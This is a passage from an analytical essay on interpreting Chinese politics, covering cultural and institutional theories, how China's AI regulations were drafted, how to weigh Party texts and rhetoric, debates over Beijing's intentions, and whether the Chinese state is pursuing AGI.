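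Taiwan is harder for both men to explain. Its people shared much of the mainland's Confucian heritage, and the Nationalist Party ruled them under martial law until 1987. In 1996 they elected their president directly for the first time. A defender of the theory could reply that fifty years as a Japanese colony and decades of American influence had already changed Taiwan's culture. That may be true, but a culture that can change so much in a few decades is a poor basis for a long-range forecast.

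### Exams, autocracy and innovation

Yasheng Huang, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers a newer theory that relies less on childhood. His book *The Rise and Fall of the East* starts with the imperial civil service examination, or *keju*, which the Sui dynasty introduced in 587. The exam tested Confucian texts and was open in principle to all men. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor (2023), Huang argued that even those who failed had therefore spent years learning not to question doctrine. He said the exam also drew the most talented men into government, which left commerce, science and independent intellectual life with fewer able people. In his view, the result was a very stable autocracy that discouraged new ideas.

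Huang thinks the Communist Party has extended this system by judging officials on measurable results, such as economic growth. His answer to the Taiwan problem is that the Nationalists never shut out Western ideas as completely as the Communists did, and that Taiwan had churches and social groups independent of the state. This explanation depends as much on organisations as on attitudes.

Huang bases his forecast on a distinction between scale and scope. A large, uniform country has scale, meaning many engineers, a huge market and plenty of state money. Scope is diversity of ideas. Huang argues that innovation needs both, and that between 1978 and 2018 China got its scope from abroad, through foreign investors, business models and research partners. He believes that Xi has since destroyed that scope. In November 2023, Huang predicted that the damage would soon show, and that slower growth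 would eventually reduce the advantage of scale as well.

Fourteen months later DeepSeek released R1, which Singer and Sheehan judge comparable to the most advanced American models. Magnus (2025), in *China's innovation paradox*, calls the company "an island of technological excellence" and argues that what Chinese innovators can achieve is limited without more political freedom. But Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and others also make strong models, so DeepSeek no longer looks like an isolated success. If Huang's theory means that Xi's China cannot keep up in an advanced technology, AI is strong evidence against it.

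A narrower version of the theory is still plausible. Many of China's AI engineers and companies developed their skills during the open decades, so the damage might take longer to appear. Chinese laboratories have also mostly been catching up, which may require less diversity of ideas than inventing something new. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the year to early 2025, only partly because of American restrictions. A better test would be whether Chinese laboratories originate the next major change in how people build AI. If they don't, the shortage of chips might be the reason, and Huang gave no date by which the decline should be visible.

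Chinese scholars draw different lessons from the same history. Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* presents the views of Huang Ping, who thinks that China's traditional preference for application over breakthroughs has strengths as well as weaknesses. He considers huge state spending on basic research uneconomic. Yasheng Huang also sees a weakness in original science, and he takes it as a reason to open the country up.

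### The institutional alternative

The Party's targets for officials may come more from Leninism than from Confucianism. The Soviet Union also set targets and controlled careers, and it had no Confucian exams. In a Leninist system, one disciplined party bans serious rivals and puts its members in charge of every important organisation. The Chinese Communist Party chooses governors, generals, judges and the heads of large state companies, and this control over appointments would be enough to explain why the governor obeyed.

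Leninist organisation is also only a partial explanation. Soviet advisers helped the Nationalists reorganise along Leninist lines in the 1920s, yet the party later allowed competitive elections in Taiwan and gave up the presidency when it lost the 2000 election. By then it had permitted local elections and a large private economy for decades. The Communist Party has been much more thorough in preventing anyone from organising outside its control.

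China's leaders put the survival of the regime first, and the state security minister has warned that AI could threaten it. The Fairbank Center's *Foreign Relations and Security* summarises research by Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai on how the Party has embedded itself in companies to protect the regime. Foreign governments then distrust those companies, which makes Beijing feel less secure.

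"Regime security", like Pye's "ambivalence", can be used to explain opposite policies. It could explain both Beijing's crackdown on technology companies in 2020 and its relaxation of AI rules in 2023, since disorder and a weak economy both threaten the Party. The idea is more useful when tied to a particular danger. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot talks to one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Tiananmen does much less political damage than a social media post that millions of people see. This may help explain why regulators have become a little more relaxed about chatbots. It also implies that they would be stricter about an AI product that helped strangers organise.

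### Who is "China"?

In 1988 Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg published *Policy Making in China*, a study of how the government made decisions about energy, including offshore oil and the Three Gorges Dam. They found that central ministries and provinces had the same rank, so neither could give the other orders. A large project needed the agreement of many such bodies, and any of them could delay it. Policy therefore required long bargaining and changed slowly, even though voters had no say in it. Scholars call this system fragmented authoritarianism.

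Xi has centralised a lot of power since then. He removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and he has moved decisions from government ministries to Party commissions that he or his allies lead. When he takes a side, officials have little room to resist. But he cannot take a side on every issue, and ministries still compete over the rest. When the final rules on generative AI came out in 2023, the NDRC signed second, after the CAC, whose dominance of AI policy it had begun to challenge. Chinese officials care about the order of signatures because it affects budgets and careers.

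It is therefore risky to write that "China wants" something. For example, the impossible demand for accuracy in the April 2023 draft appears to have come from one bureau of the CAC, and the final rules softened it that July.

The phrase does less harm when a few top leaders make the decision themselves, as they would with a war over Taiwan or an AI treaty with Washington. Even then, "Xi wants" would be clearer. For most other questions, an analyst should name the body concerned and say whether it has proposed something, won agreement to it or enforced it.

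### How one AI rule was made

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows one rule from its origins to its final text, which the government adopted in December 2021. The rule covers recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what an app shows each user.

In December 2016, Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that his popular news app, Toutiao, did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for choosing which stories got attention, and Zhang had given that job to software. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, soon answered that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms. In September 2017, its website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. The following April, the CAC made app stores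 remove Toutiao for three weeks.

The CAC knew a lot about censorship but less about software. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance to set up a committee of companies, academics and think tanks to work on technical standards and a voluntary pledge. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee included recommendation algorithms in a long list of subjects that needed new rules. Sheehan regards this as a success for the CAC, which had got its own issue onto the leadership's agenda.

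Meanwhile, journalists and sociologists had raised the problem of how algorithms treated workers. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu*, drawing on years of academic research, described how the algorithms of two food delivery companies gave riders so little time that they ran red lights, sometimes with fatal results. The article caused a public outcry. Advisers who helped draft the rule told Sheehan that the article was the reason it came to include a clause protecting the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. The authorities had less sympathy for riders who organised, and police often detained the leaders of their strikes.

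A bureau of the CAC wrote the text. Such a bureau may consult more than a hundred outside experts before it sends a draft to the rest of the CAC, then to other ministries, then to the public, and finally to the ministries again. In this case, the CAC published the draft alone in August 2021, but three other bodies signed the final version. One was the market regulator, which was then pursuing big technology companies for monopolistic behaviour. It was probably responsible for a new clause against using algorithms to compete unfairly.

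The rule also set up a registry of algorithms. A Chinese law professor had proposed one in 2016, and during the drafting an expert pointed the CAC to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies used. At first the registry was little more than a filing system. In 2023 regulators started accepting filings only once they were satisfied that the model was safe, which made registration work more like licensing.

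Xi's influence was indirect. He had called for "common prosperity", which encouraged the campaign against monopolies, and he had demanded that official media serve the Party. Sheehan finds no sign that Xi wrote AI rules himself. But advisers may exaggerate their own importance, and leaders who can safely delegate rules for consumer apps might handle decisions about scarce chips or military AI very differently.

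### Outcomes that no leader chose

Companies and local officials can also take Chinese AI in directions the leadership did not plan. Toutiao became China's most popular news app while undermining the Party's control of the news. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its success seems to have surprised the country's leaders. They have since embraced the company, but they did not plan its R1 model.

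Lobbying can also backfire. In 2020 Tencent's research institute published a report urging people to say "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfake", partly to discourage heavy regulation. The CAC adopted the term but gave it a much broader definition, so its 2022 rule covered AI-generated text and ordinary images as well as faked faces. Sheehan thinks the report may have helped widen the rule.

Local governments respond to signals from Beijing because their officials want to look competent and attract investment. After the 2017 AI plan, provinces and cities competed to become AI hubs. They did much the same after DeepSeek's success, although many were deep in debt. Liaoning, a province in the industrial north-east, announced that its AI industry would be worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. An official can take credit for a new project at once and leave the debts to a successor. If thirty provinces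 do this, the country may end up with far more AI projects than anyone in Beijing thinks sensible. An analyst who treats all this spending as China's strategy will therefore overestimate how much of it the leadership intended.

### When leaders misjudge a crisis

Institutions also affect what leaders know. In *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (2023), political scientist Tyler Jost asks when China's leaders are likely to misjudge a confrontation. He compares three ways of organising the flow of information from diplomats, soldiers and spies. In an integrated system, these bureaucracies report to the leader and can challenge each other's claims. In a siloed system, they report to the leader but share little with each other, so nobody corrects their mistakes. In a fragmented system, they struggle to get information to the leader at all.

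Jost illustrates the theory with three crises: Beijing's fear in 1962 that the Nationalists were about to invade from Taiwan, the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, and the 2001 collision that forced an American spy plane to land on Hainan. He finds that China is more prone to miscalculate when its institutions are fragmented or siloed. In the Soviet case, Chinese diplomats privately doubted that the threat was as severe as Mao believed and thought there were better options than conflict, but their views did not reach him effectively.

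Jost argues in *Bureaucracies at War* that leaders put up with bad information because the institutions that inform them best also give officials the power to punish them. The book tests this theory on data from many countries and on detailed studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States. According to Mastro's *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, the book's main finding is that institutional design explains leaders' foreign policy misjudgements better than regime type or personality does. This is hard to establish because leaders choose their institutions. If a suspicious leader silenced his advisers and was also reckless, his personality would explain both the institutions and the misjudgements.

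Jost's work suggests that not every aggressive act by Beijing is part of a plan. In early 2023 a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States and caused a diplomatic crisis. In *The Bad Advice Plaguing Beijing's Foreign Policy*, Jost (2023) thinks Xi would probably not have approved the operation if he had known the consequences. Similarly, if Chinese intelligence told Xi that an American AI laboratory was about to build a decisive weapon, and no other agency could question the report, he might take drastic action he had never intended.

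### Predicting from institutions

A recent rule on AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or lovers, is a small test of how well China's policies can be predicted from its institutions. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have required companies to get each user's consent before training models on their conversations, and its wording was broad enough to cover almost any chatbot. In February, Singer and Sheehan (2026) predicted in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the government would probably soften or drop the consent requirement and would not apply the whole rule to all chatbots. They reasoned that keeping the requirement or applying the whole rule that broadly would make Chinese companies less competitive, which regulators had been trying to avoid for three years.

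Both predictions came true in April. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* compares the draft with the final rule. The final rule requires consent only for sensitive personal information, and it exempts customer service, work assistants and other services without continuous emotional interaction. The government also added tougher penalties and banned companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, neither of which Singer and Sheehan had predicted. Pye's theory would have fitted both versions equally well, so it could not have helped anyone predict which clauses would change.

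Two correct predictions about one rule are weak evidence for forecasting from institutions, and anyone who remembered how the 2023 rules had changed might have made them. Still, analysts can observe drafts, signatures, budgets and promotions, and a forecast based on them can be proved wrong within months. Institutions are most useful for predicting routine policy, where officials face the same incentives year after year. They are less useful when Xi overrides those incentives, and analysts can learn little from them about how he would weigh the Party's survival against a lead in AI.

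The evidence is also getting harder to collect. Sinocities' *You Don't Understand China!*, by an American who has studied the country for 17 years, reports that archives which opened in the 1990s have closed again. When he was researching Xiong'an, a new city that Xi has championed, an old friend at a Beijing university was afraid even to write him a letter of introduction.

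## Reading what the Party says

As archives close and Chinese friends grow afraid to write letters, outsiders have to rely more on what the Party publishes. It publishes so much that anyone with a firm opinion about Beijing can usually find a quotation to match it. Xi's speeches fill thousands of pages, the *People's Daily* comes out every morning, and ministries, provinces and universities add commentaries. Specialists therefore spend much of their time deciding which texts deserve attention and what the words mean.

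### Which texts count

An authoritative text is a Chinese document or article whose outlet, author or approval process ties it to the Party leadership. Most specialists would accept a ranking of these texts roughly like this one, though they would argue about the details.

| Text | Who stands behind it | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee documents, Party congress reports | The leadership as a group | Agreed policy |
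| Speeches by Xi and other top leaders | The speaker and the staff who edit the published version | The speaker's priorities |
| *People's Daily* editorials, articles in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* | Senior Party editors | The current official line |
| Articles by academics and think tanks | The author, within limits set by censors | Which opinions the Party tolerates |
| *Global Times* columns, books by retired officers | The author, and a publisher who wants readers | The nationalist mood |

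Central Committee documents rank high because many people have to agree on them. A speech by Xi may matter as much in practice, but the Party often publishes his speeches months or years later, and only in part.

The byline matters as well as the newspaper. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese official media, explains that the byline "a commentator from this paper" means top staff wrote the piece to represent views at senior levels of the Party. During the Hong Kong protests, one commentary with this byline ruled out any compromise on sovereignty. The same words from a professor would have been much weaker evidence that Beijing would refuse to bargain.

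Analysts also count how often leaders are named in Party media. Lingua Sinica found Xi's name in close to 600 *People's Daily* headlines in 2025, more than three times as many as the premier, Li Qiang. These counts are decent evidence of who is in charge, but not of what he plans to do.

Lower-ranking texts are useful when the leadership hasn't settled a question or its members disagree. *Chinese Politics Since Hu Jintao* (2023) compares official and semi-official publications and finds a struggle between left and right behind the Party's public unity. Zeng, Xiao and Breslin studied 108 articles by Chinese scholars on "core interests", Beijing's term for matters on which it won't bargain. They warned that their findings would make the term's meaning less clear.

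A retired colonel is near the bottom of the ranking. In 2010 Liu Mingfu, a senior colonel who taught at the PLA's National Defence University, published *The China Dream*, which urged China to overtake the United States as the world's leading power. Foreign writers have quoted it ever since. But Liu was not announcing policy, and bold books sell. Foreigners who look for such a quotation are also almost certain to find one. Suppose 200 serving and retired officers comment in public, and each has a 2 percent chance of calling for Chinese dominance, whatever the leadership intends. The chance that at least one will do so is 98 percent, so finding such a quotation is very weak evidence of the leadership's intentions.

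The same ranking applies to texts about AI. When Zhu Songchun proposed giving AI the same status as the atomic bomb programme, he showed what one well-connected scientist wanted. An article on AI in *Qiushi*, such as the one it published in November 2026, deserves more weight than a livelier column in the *Global Times*. But a text's rank indicates only whose position it represents, and the leadership can be insincere even in its most authoritative documents.

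### Fixed phrases

Chinese officials repeat many set phrases, called *tifa*, word for word. Analysts watch for phrases that appear, change slightly or disappear, because any of these may signal a change in policy. In late 2003 Chinese leaders began to speak of the country's "peaceful rise", but by mid-2004 they had mostly replaced this with "peaceful development". Some people in Beijing had worried that "rise" would frighten foreigners, and others that "peaceful" would make China's threats against Taiwan less believable. An attentive reader could tell from the change that there had been an argument, but not that China planned to do anything differently.

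Readers can also easily mistake an ordinary slogan for a coded statement of policy. In November 2020 the US State Department's policy planning staff published a study of China's ambitions that quoted Xi as promising "a future where we will win the initiative and have the dominant position". The passage came from a 2013 speech, part of which *Qiushi* printed in 2019. The staff took the words as evidence that Beijing wants global hegemony, and the historian Hal Brands cited them when he wrote that the debate about China's intentions was growing stale.

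In *Translation Matters*, Johnston checked the Chinese original. Xi's phrase is 赢得主动、赢得优势、赢得未来, literally "win the initiative, win the advantage, win the future". The punctuation marks it as a list, and Chinese writers, including Xi, change the order freely. The State Department had moved the second item to the end and translated "advantage" as "dominant position". Dictionaries allow that translation, but official English versions usually use "advantage".

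Johnston then looked at who else used the phrase, which he calls a "rhetorical fist pump". Officials had applied it to high technology in Hunan, city planning in Inner Mongolia, lazy young Party members and schoolchildren's futures. If it were a code for world domination, it ought to be common in writing about foreign policy, but only one of the 381 articles Johnston found about Xi's diplomatic thought contained it. It was also missing from three volumes of speeches that Xi gave to the armed forces between 2012 and 2016, which the Party had printed for internal use. When Xinhua, the state news agency, published a guide to the *Qiushi* article, it left the phrase out.

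He accepts that some secret document might support the State Department's reading, though he knows of none. His work removes one piece of evidence that China wants to dominate, but doesn't show that China has no such wish. People who relied heavily on that evidence should be less confident now.

### Counting the Party's words

Johnston studied one phrase closely. In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan studied three on a much larger scale. They used software to track how the language changed in about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, taking their material from the *People's Daily*, *Qiushi* and the speeches of senior officials.

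Two of the Party's phrases worry foreign readers. "Struggle" (斗争) is an old Maoist word that Xi has revived, and "the rise of the East, decline of the West" (东升西降) sounds like a boast. A third phrase, "no intention to replace the United States" (无意取代美国), is a reassurance.

"Struggle" referred mostly to domestic problems such as corruption and poverty, according to a reader's review posted with the authors' interview on Sinica Podcast. In their *Foreign Affairs* article *What China Doesn't Want*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) found the well-known phrase about East and West in only 32 *People's Daily* articles. They say that when Xi uses it, he often goes on to say that China does not intend to change the United States or replace it. They found that cooperation was the main theme of the 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024 in which Xi referred to the United States. They also closely read 290 speeches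 by Xi and two of his foreign ministers, and found no stated desire to be a hegemon that sets the world's rules alone.

They conclude that China is a status quo power, more concerned with stability than with expansion. They argue that its aims are clear, limited and inherited from earlier dynasties. In their account, China cares about its borders, foreign trade, and control of Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang.

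Some of their evidence is open to more than one reading. They emphasize that Xi did not call for Chinese hegemony or global leadership in his 2021 speech for the Party's centenary. But in the same speech he called for "a human community with a shared future". Chinese diplomats present this as a plea for cooperation, while some foreign analysts think it means a world order arranged around China. Counting how often Xi uses the phrase can't settle which reading is right.

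Other readers of official texts have noticed more change. Kewalramani (2024), of the Takshashila Institution in India, told a US congressional commission that speeches, official media and policies indicated "a significant revision" in the leadership's outlook. Both accounts could be correct, because a government may come to see the world as more dangerous without changing what it wants.

### The replies

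In summer 2026, the journal *International Security*, which had published the study, printed four letters about it and a reply from its authors.

Jamie Gruffydd-Jones of the University of Kent welcomed the challenge to conventional opinion but thought the title overstated the findings. Gruffydd-Jones wrote that the data show "what China says it wants". Kang, Wong and Chan had admitted that the stated goals might be empty, but argued that Beijing at least wanted its own people to believe in them. Gruffydd-Jones replied that what a government wants people to believe may differ from what it believes itself.

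Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall objected to the counting, arguing that a search for "the United States" will miss the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to attack it. Chinese officials complain of "certain countries" or "external forces", and the PLA prepares to fight a "strong enemy", a term whose history Beauchamp-Mustafaga traced in *Dare to Face the "Strong Enemy"*.

Euphemisms can skew a search for remarks about a country, because they may be more common in hostile remarks than in friendly ones. Imagine that Xi makes 100 friendly remarks about the United States and 100 hostile ones, and names the country in 90 of the friendly remarks but only 20 of the hostile ones. A search for its name will find 110 remarks, 82 percent of them friendly, although the true share is half. Adding more speeches won't correct this. The researcher has to search for the euphemisms too, and read enough of the results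 to tell which country Xi meant.

Word counts can also mislead when a word is part of a set phrase. China Media Project gives the example of *minzhu* ("democracy"), which appears in Party documents as part of "democratic centralism", the Leninist rule that members must obey a decision once the Party has made it. A rise in the count of *minzhu* could mean that the Party had become more concerned with discipline.

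Doshi's letter questioned how Kang, Wong and Chan had chosen their evidence. Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*, by the political scientist Minran Liu, summarises the charge as cherry-picking that makes it easy to mistake a lack of evidence for something as evidence against it. The fourth letter came from Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou of the Swedish Defence University, who has argued elsewhere that researchers should combine computer counts with close reading. Kang and his co-authors had done both, so their conclusions depend heavily on how they chose the passages they read closely.

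In Asia Times, Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu had made a criticism similar to Doshi's. Governments leave whatever sounds dishonourable out of their speeches. Chinese officials never announce that they intend to bully a neighbour, hack a foreign company or take a hostage, yet Roy says all these things happen.

Beijing's silence about hegemony may be only weak evidence that its aims are limited. Suppose that a Beijing with limited aims would avoid any talk of hegemony 99 percent of the time, and that a Beijing bent on dominating the world would avoid it 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so the silence would raise an analyst's confidence in limited aims from 50 percent to 52 percent. It would count for more if ambitious states usually boasted, as some have. Soviet leaders talked openly of world revolution, and Kang and colleagues note that American politicians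 speak freely of their country's primacy. But imperial Japan said it was freeing Asia from Western imperialism.

Nearly a year before the letters appeared, Kang and colleagues defended the use of official speech as evidence in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that leaders take great care to explain their goals to their own people, and that even exaggerated propaganda can contain valuable clues to what those leaders think. In a January 2026 article for East Asia Forum, republished by Pearls and Irritations as *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*, they repeated that Chinese rhetoric has been clear and consistent.

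They also rely on what China has done. The Nationalist government's 1948 map of China's South China Sea claim had eleven dashes. The Communists removed two in 1957, apparently to please North Vietnam, leaving today's nine. Roy answers that Beijing has recently made modest new claims, notably against Bhutan, and that its old claims were already vast. He thinks the biggest change is in how hard China pushes them. Ghiselli (2026) makes much the same point about China's appetite for risk. This disagreement is partly about what "intention" means. If it includes the risks a government will take as well as its goals, China's intentions can change even if its list of claims doesn't.

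### Two searches for a plan

Doshi had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from similar material. His book *The Long Game* (2021) argues that China has pursued a strategy since the end of the Cold War to displace the United States, first in Asia and then in the world. He later helped run China policy in Joe Biden's White House. GeopolX's profile *Rush Doshi* describes how he assembled a large collection of Chinese-language Party congress reports, leaders' memoirs and other documents.

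Doshi first asked what the leadership said about American power in its most authoritative texts, then whether the Party had institutions able to coordinate a strategy, and finally whether China had behaved as the strategy required. He looked for changes that happened at about the same time in military, economic and diplomatic policy. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for instance, China spent heavily on submarines, mines and missiles that could keep the US Navy at a distance. After the 2008 financial crisis convinced its leaders that America was weakening, it turned in earnest to aircraft carriers, which are more useful for projecting power. In the same years it went from joining regional organisations to founding them.

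Each of these changes has other possible causes. By 2008 China was much richer and its shipyards were better, so it might have built carriers anyway. Several policies changing together is stronger evidence than any single change, but economic growth could affect them all at once too. Doshi also has to choose which texts matter most, and a critic could accuse him of the same cherry-picking he sees in Kang's work. But he made claims about behaviour and dates, which others can check. If China had built its carriers in 1995, or had never built them, that would have counted against his theory.

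Michael Pillsbury, who advised the Pentagon on China for decades, makes the bolder claim in *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015) that Chinese hardliners have followed a secret plan to replace the United States as the leading superpower by 2049, a century after the revolution. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Hundred-Year Marathon* summarises the premise as a massive campaign of deception, in which these hardliners convinced the West that China meant no harm.

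His argument has some merit. Many American officials in the 1990s did treat Chinese hawks as a fringe, and some of what the hawks wanted, such as a powerful navy, has since become policy. A state with a hidden plan would also try to look harmless, so its reassurances are not good evidence that it is.

Even so, China specialists reviewed the book harshly. Mattis (2015), in *A Shaky Case for Chinese Deception*, criticized its vague evidence and the "sloppy use" of it. Mattis, who was no apologist for Beijing, thought the book would undermine its own warning. Blanchette, in *A Secret Plot by an Ancient Civilization to Take Over the World*, called it "a very bad book" and said its controversial thesis was not the reason.

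Some of Pillsbury's evidence comes from defectors he does not identify, so nobody else can question them, and some comes from nationalist authors such as Liu Mingfu. His translations also tend to favour his thesis. For example, *datong* is a Confucian term for an ideal society in which people care for one another's parents and children, usually translated as "great unity" or "great harmony". Pillsbury takes it to mean an era in which a single power dominates the world. A Chinese leader could conceivably use the word with that in mind, but Pillsbury can't cite the word as evidence of that intention when the meaning comes from his own translation.

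### "Hide and bide"

Both men attach great importance to 韬光养晦 (*taoguang yanghui*), a four-character phrase that Deng Xiaoping made famous. Deng and his successors used it to describe how China should behave after the Tiananmen killings and the collapse of communism in Europe had left it isolated.

| Translation | Who uses it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Hide brightness, nourish obscurity" | Nearly literal | Avoiding attention, for whatever reason |
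| "Keep a low profile" | Chinese officials and many scholars | Modesty |
| "Hide our capacities and bide our time" | The Pentagon, in its reports on the Chinese military | Waiting for an opportunity |
| Overthrow the old hegemon once you are strong enough | Pillsbury, explaining the allusion | Revenge |

The characters contain no word for time or waiting, so "bide our time" is an interpretation, though a plausible one. In the *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a novel that most educated Chinese people know, the future ruler Liu Bei takes up vegetable gardening to seem harmless while living at the mercy of the warlord Cao Cao. The narrator describes the trick with a shortened form of Deng's phrase, and Liu Bei later escapes and founds his own kingdom. But writers have also used the idiom for scholars who withdrew from public life with no plan to return, and the dictionary definition fits both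 uses.

Around 1990 some foreign communists hoped that China would take over the leadership of their movement from the Soviet Union. Deng refused, and "never claim leadership" joined *taoguang yanghui* ("keep a low profile") in the same set of maxims. In April 1992 he told colleagues that if China carried on with *taoguang yanghui* for some years, it would become a real political power and its words would carry more weight in the world. The translation "keep a low profile" is therefore misleading if it suggests that Deng wanted China to stay in the background forever. He expected restraint to make the country stronger. But wanting more influence, as most medium-sized countries do, is far from wanting to overthrow anybody.

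Later changes to the phrase fit the idea of conditional restraint. In 2009 Hu Jintao told Chinese diplomats to keep to it but also to "actively" get things done. Under Xi, officials began to speak of "striving for achievement" instead. Stevens (2025), in *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command*, cites an article on this shift by the Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong, whose English term for the earlier approach is "keeping a low profile". Doshi makes the strongest case that restraint depended on power. He shows that leaders tied the phrase to the balance of power between China and the United States, which implies they would revise it when that balance changed.

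They did revise it, but this doesn't prove that they had always planned to do what China now does. Deng may have wanted to keep China's choices open and let his successors decide what to do with its strength. An American reader who knows only the English words "bide our time" will probably assume that there was already a finished plan, but the Chinese wording is better evidence of an intention to wait than of a plan.

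### Does propaganda bind the people who write it?

The newsletter Pekingnology argues that Beijing's peaceful statements are useful evidence of its intentions because Beijing also makes them to its own citizens. It tells them on the evening news, in Party training and in primary schools that China is peaceful and does not seek hegemony. If leaders later broke their word, the newsletter argues, they would have to explain themselves to 1.4 billion people who had learned to expect something else.

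In survey experiments published in 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe asked people in China to judge their government's handling of territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved more when the government explicitly threatened to use force and then did nothing. So failing to act on official words can hurt a government's public standing even without elections. But respondents liked vague tough talk even when the government didn't act on it, and they were readier to accept restraint if the government justified it by promising future success.

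Explicit statements thus seem to bind leaders more than vague ones, and "China will never seek hegemony" is very vague. No Chinese government would describe its own conduct as hegemonic. Beijing could call its 1979 invasion of Vietnam a counterattack. In September 2015 Xi stood beside Barack Obama at the White House and said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018 China had put missiles on some of them, and its officials called the weapons defensive.

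Chinese leaders have also abandoned much firmer messages. In the 1950s schoolchildren learned that friendship with the Soviet Union was eternal, but by 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops were fighting on the border. For two decades the Party taught people to hate American imperialism, but in 1972 Mao welcomed Richard Nixon to Beijing. Because the Party controls the newspapers, it can explain even large reversals to the public.

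Domestic propaganda probably constrains leaders most when it names a particular act, many people care about the subject, and leaders can't easily redescribe what they have done. Propaganda about Taiwan meets these conditions. A leader who accepted the island's formal independence would contradict decades of schoolbooks, and no editorial could hide that. In this case propaganda makes a threat more credible, but it does little for the credibility of the general promise of peace.

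### Believing only the threats

Many foreign analysts instead believe hostile statements and dismiss peaceful ones as deceit. Pekingnology calls this selection bias and questions why anyone should treat the two differently.

A government has more to gain from seeming friendly to a rival than from admitting hostility, so if its leaders are friendly in public but hostile in a meeting they expect to stay private, the private remarks deserve more weight. SCSP, an American policy group, believes, for example, that the Party had long seen the United States as an adversary but played this down in its propaganda for foreigners during the "hide and bide" years.

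The same rule fails when speakers benefit from sounding hostile. Retired officers do it to sell books, junior officials do it to show loyalty, and a government afraid of attack may do it to look dangerous. A reader who applies the rule to every threat will believe many people who were only trying to please their superiors. The sensible question in each case is what the speaker stood to gain, and from which audience, if the words were false.

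One way to test whether Beijing still hides its hostility from foreigners is to compare what it tells different audiences. If it does, the hostility should be largely confined to Chinese-language texts. *The Use of So-Called as a Propaganda Device in China* searches Xinhua's Chinese and English reports from 2003 to 2022 for things the agency discredits by calling them "so-called". The device became much more common from 2018, and rivalry with the American political system grew as a theme in both languages, so on this subject, at least, Xinhua was not reserving its hostility for readers at home.

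### Keeping deception open to refutation

Governments do deceive, so an analyst can't rule out a hidden plan merely because the idea sounds paranoid. In April 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Moscow blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a secret biological weapons plant, which would have violated a treaty the Soviet Union had signed. Either explanation could have been proved wrong, because bad meat should have sickened people wherever they bought it, whereas a leak should have sickened people downwind. After the Soviet Union collapsed, scientists led by Matthew Meselson of Harvard mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, in line with the wind, which confirmed the American suspicion.

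Pillsbury's theory is much harder to test because it treats Chinese leaders' threats against the United States as revealing the plan and their offers of friendship as concealing it. Heuer's advice to write down in advance what would change one's mind would help here. Someone who believes the theory might write that a China planning for global dominance would build a network of large overseas bases by a certain date, or would never accept inspections that could expose its plans. They would then have to lower their confidence if the bases had not appeared by that date or China let inspectors in. Liu, in Pearls and Irritations, asks what would persuade those who fear China to think again, and suggests that if nothing would, they have stopped investigating. People who believe China's aims are limited should also say what would change their minds.

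The lack of a convincing leak is also evidence against a secret plan. A plan that began in 1949 would have passed through several generations of leaders, and through purges that gave defeated officials strong reasons to talk. Suppose it had a 20 percent chance of leaking convincingly in any decade. The chance of its staying secret for seven decades would be about 21 percent, and an analyst who began by giving the plan a 50 percent chance of existing should lower that to about 17 percent. Pillsbury could answer that it did leak, to the defectors he spoke to, but that answer depends on accounts nobody else can check.

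Some Americans suspect that Beijing's talk of AI for factories and hospitals is cover for a secret race to AGI. Such a deception would be shorter and narrower than a hundred-year plan, which would make it easier both to keep secret and to investigate. Investigators could start with Chinese AI companies, which would notice if the race took their chips.

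## Whether the Chinese state is pursuing AGI

People who argue about whether China is pursuing AGI are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether Chinese laboratories want to build it, and others whether the country's leaders want it. American officials mostly worry about the narrower possibility of a national programme to build AGI before the United States does. A company could be devoted to AGI while the Politburo cared mainly about manufacturing, and the Politburo could want AGI eventually without trying to beat the United States to it. It makes sense to check what China has done openly before looking for a secret race.

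### What the laboratories want

Several Chinese laboratories say that AGI is their goal. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has acknowledged betting on three routes to it: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* reports that in September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI "a certainty" and said the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. He said that Moonshot also names AGI as a goal, and that other laboratories talk about self-improvement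 on their earnings calls.

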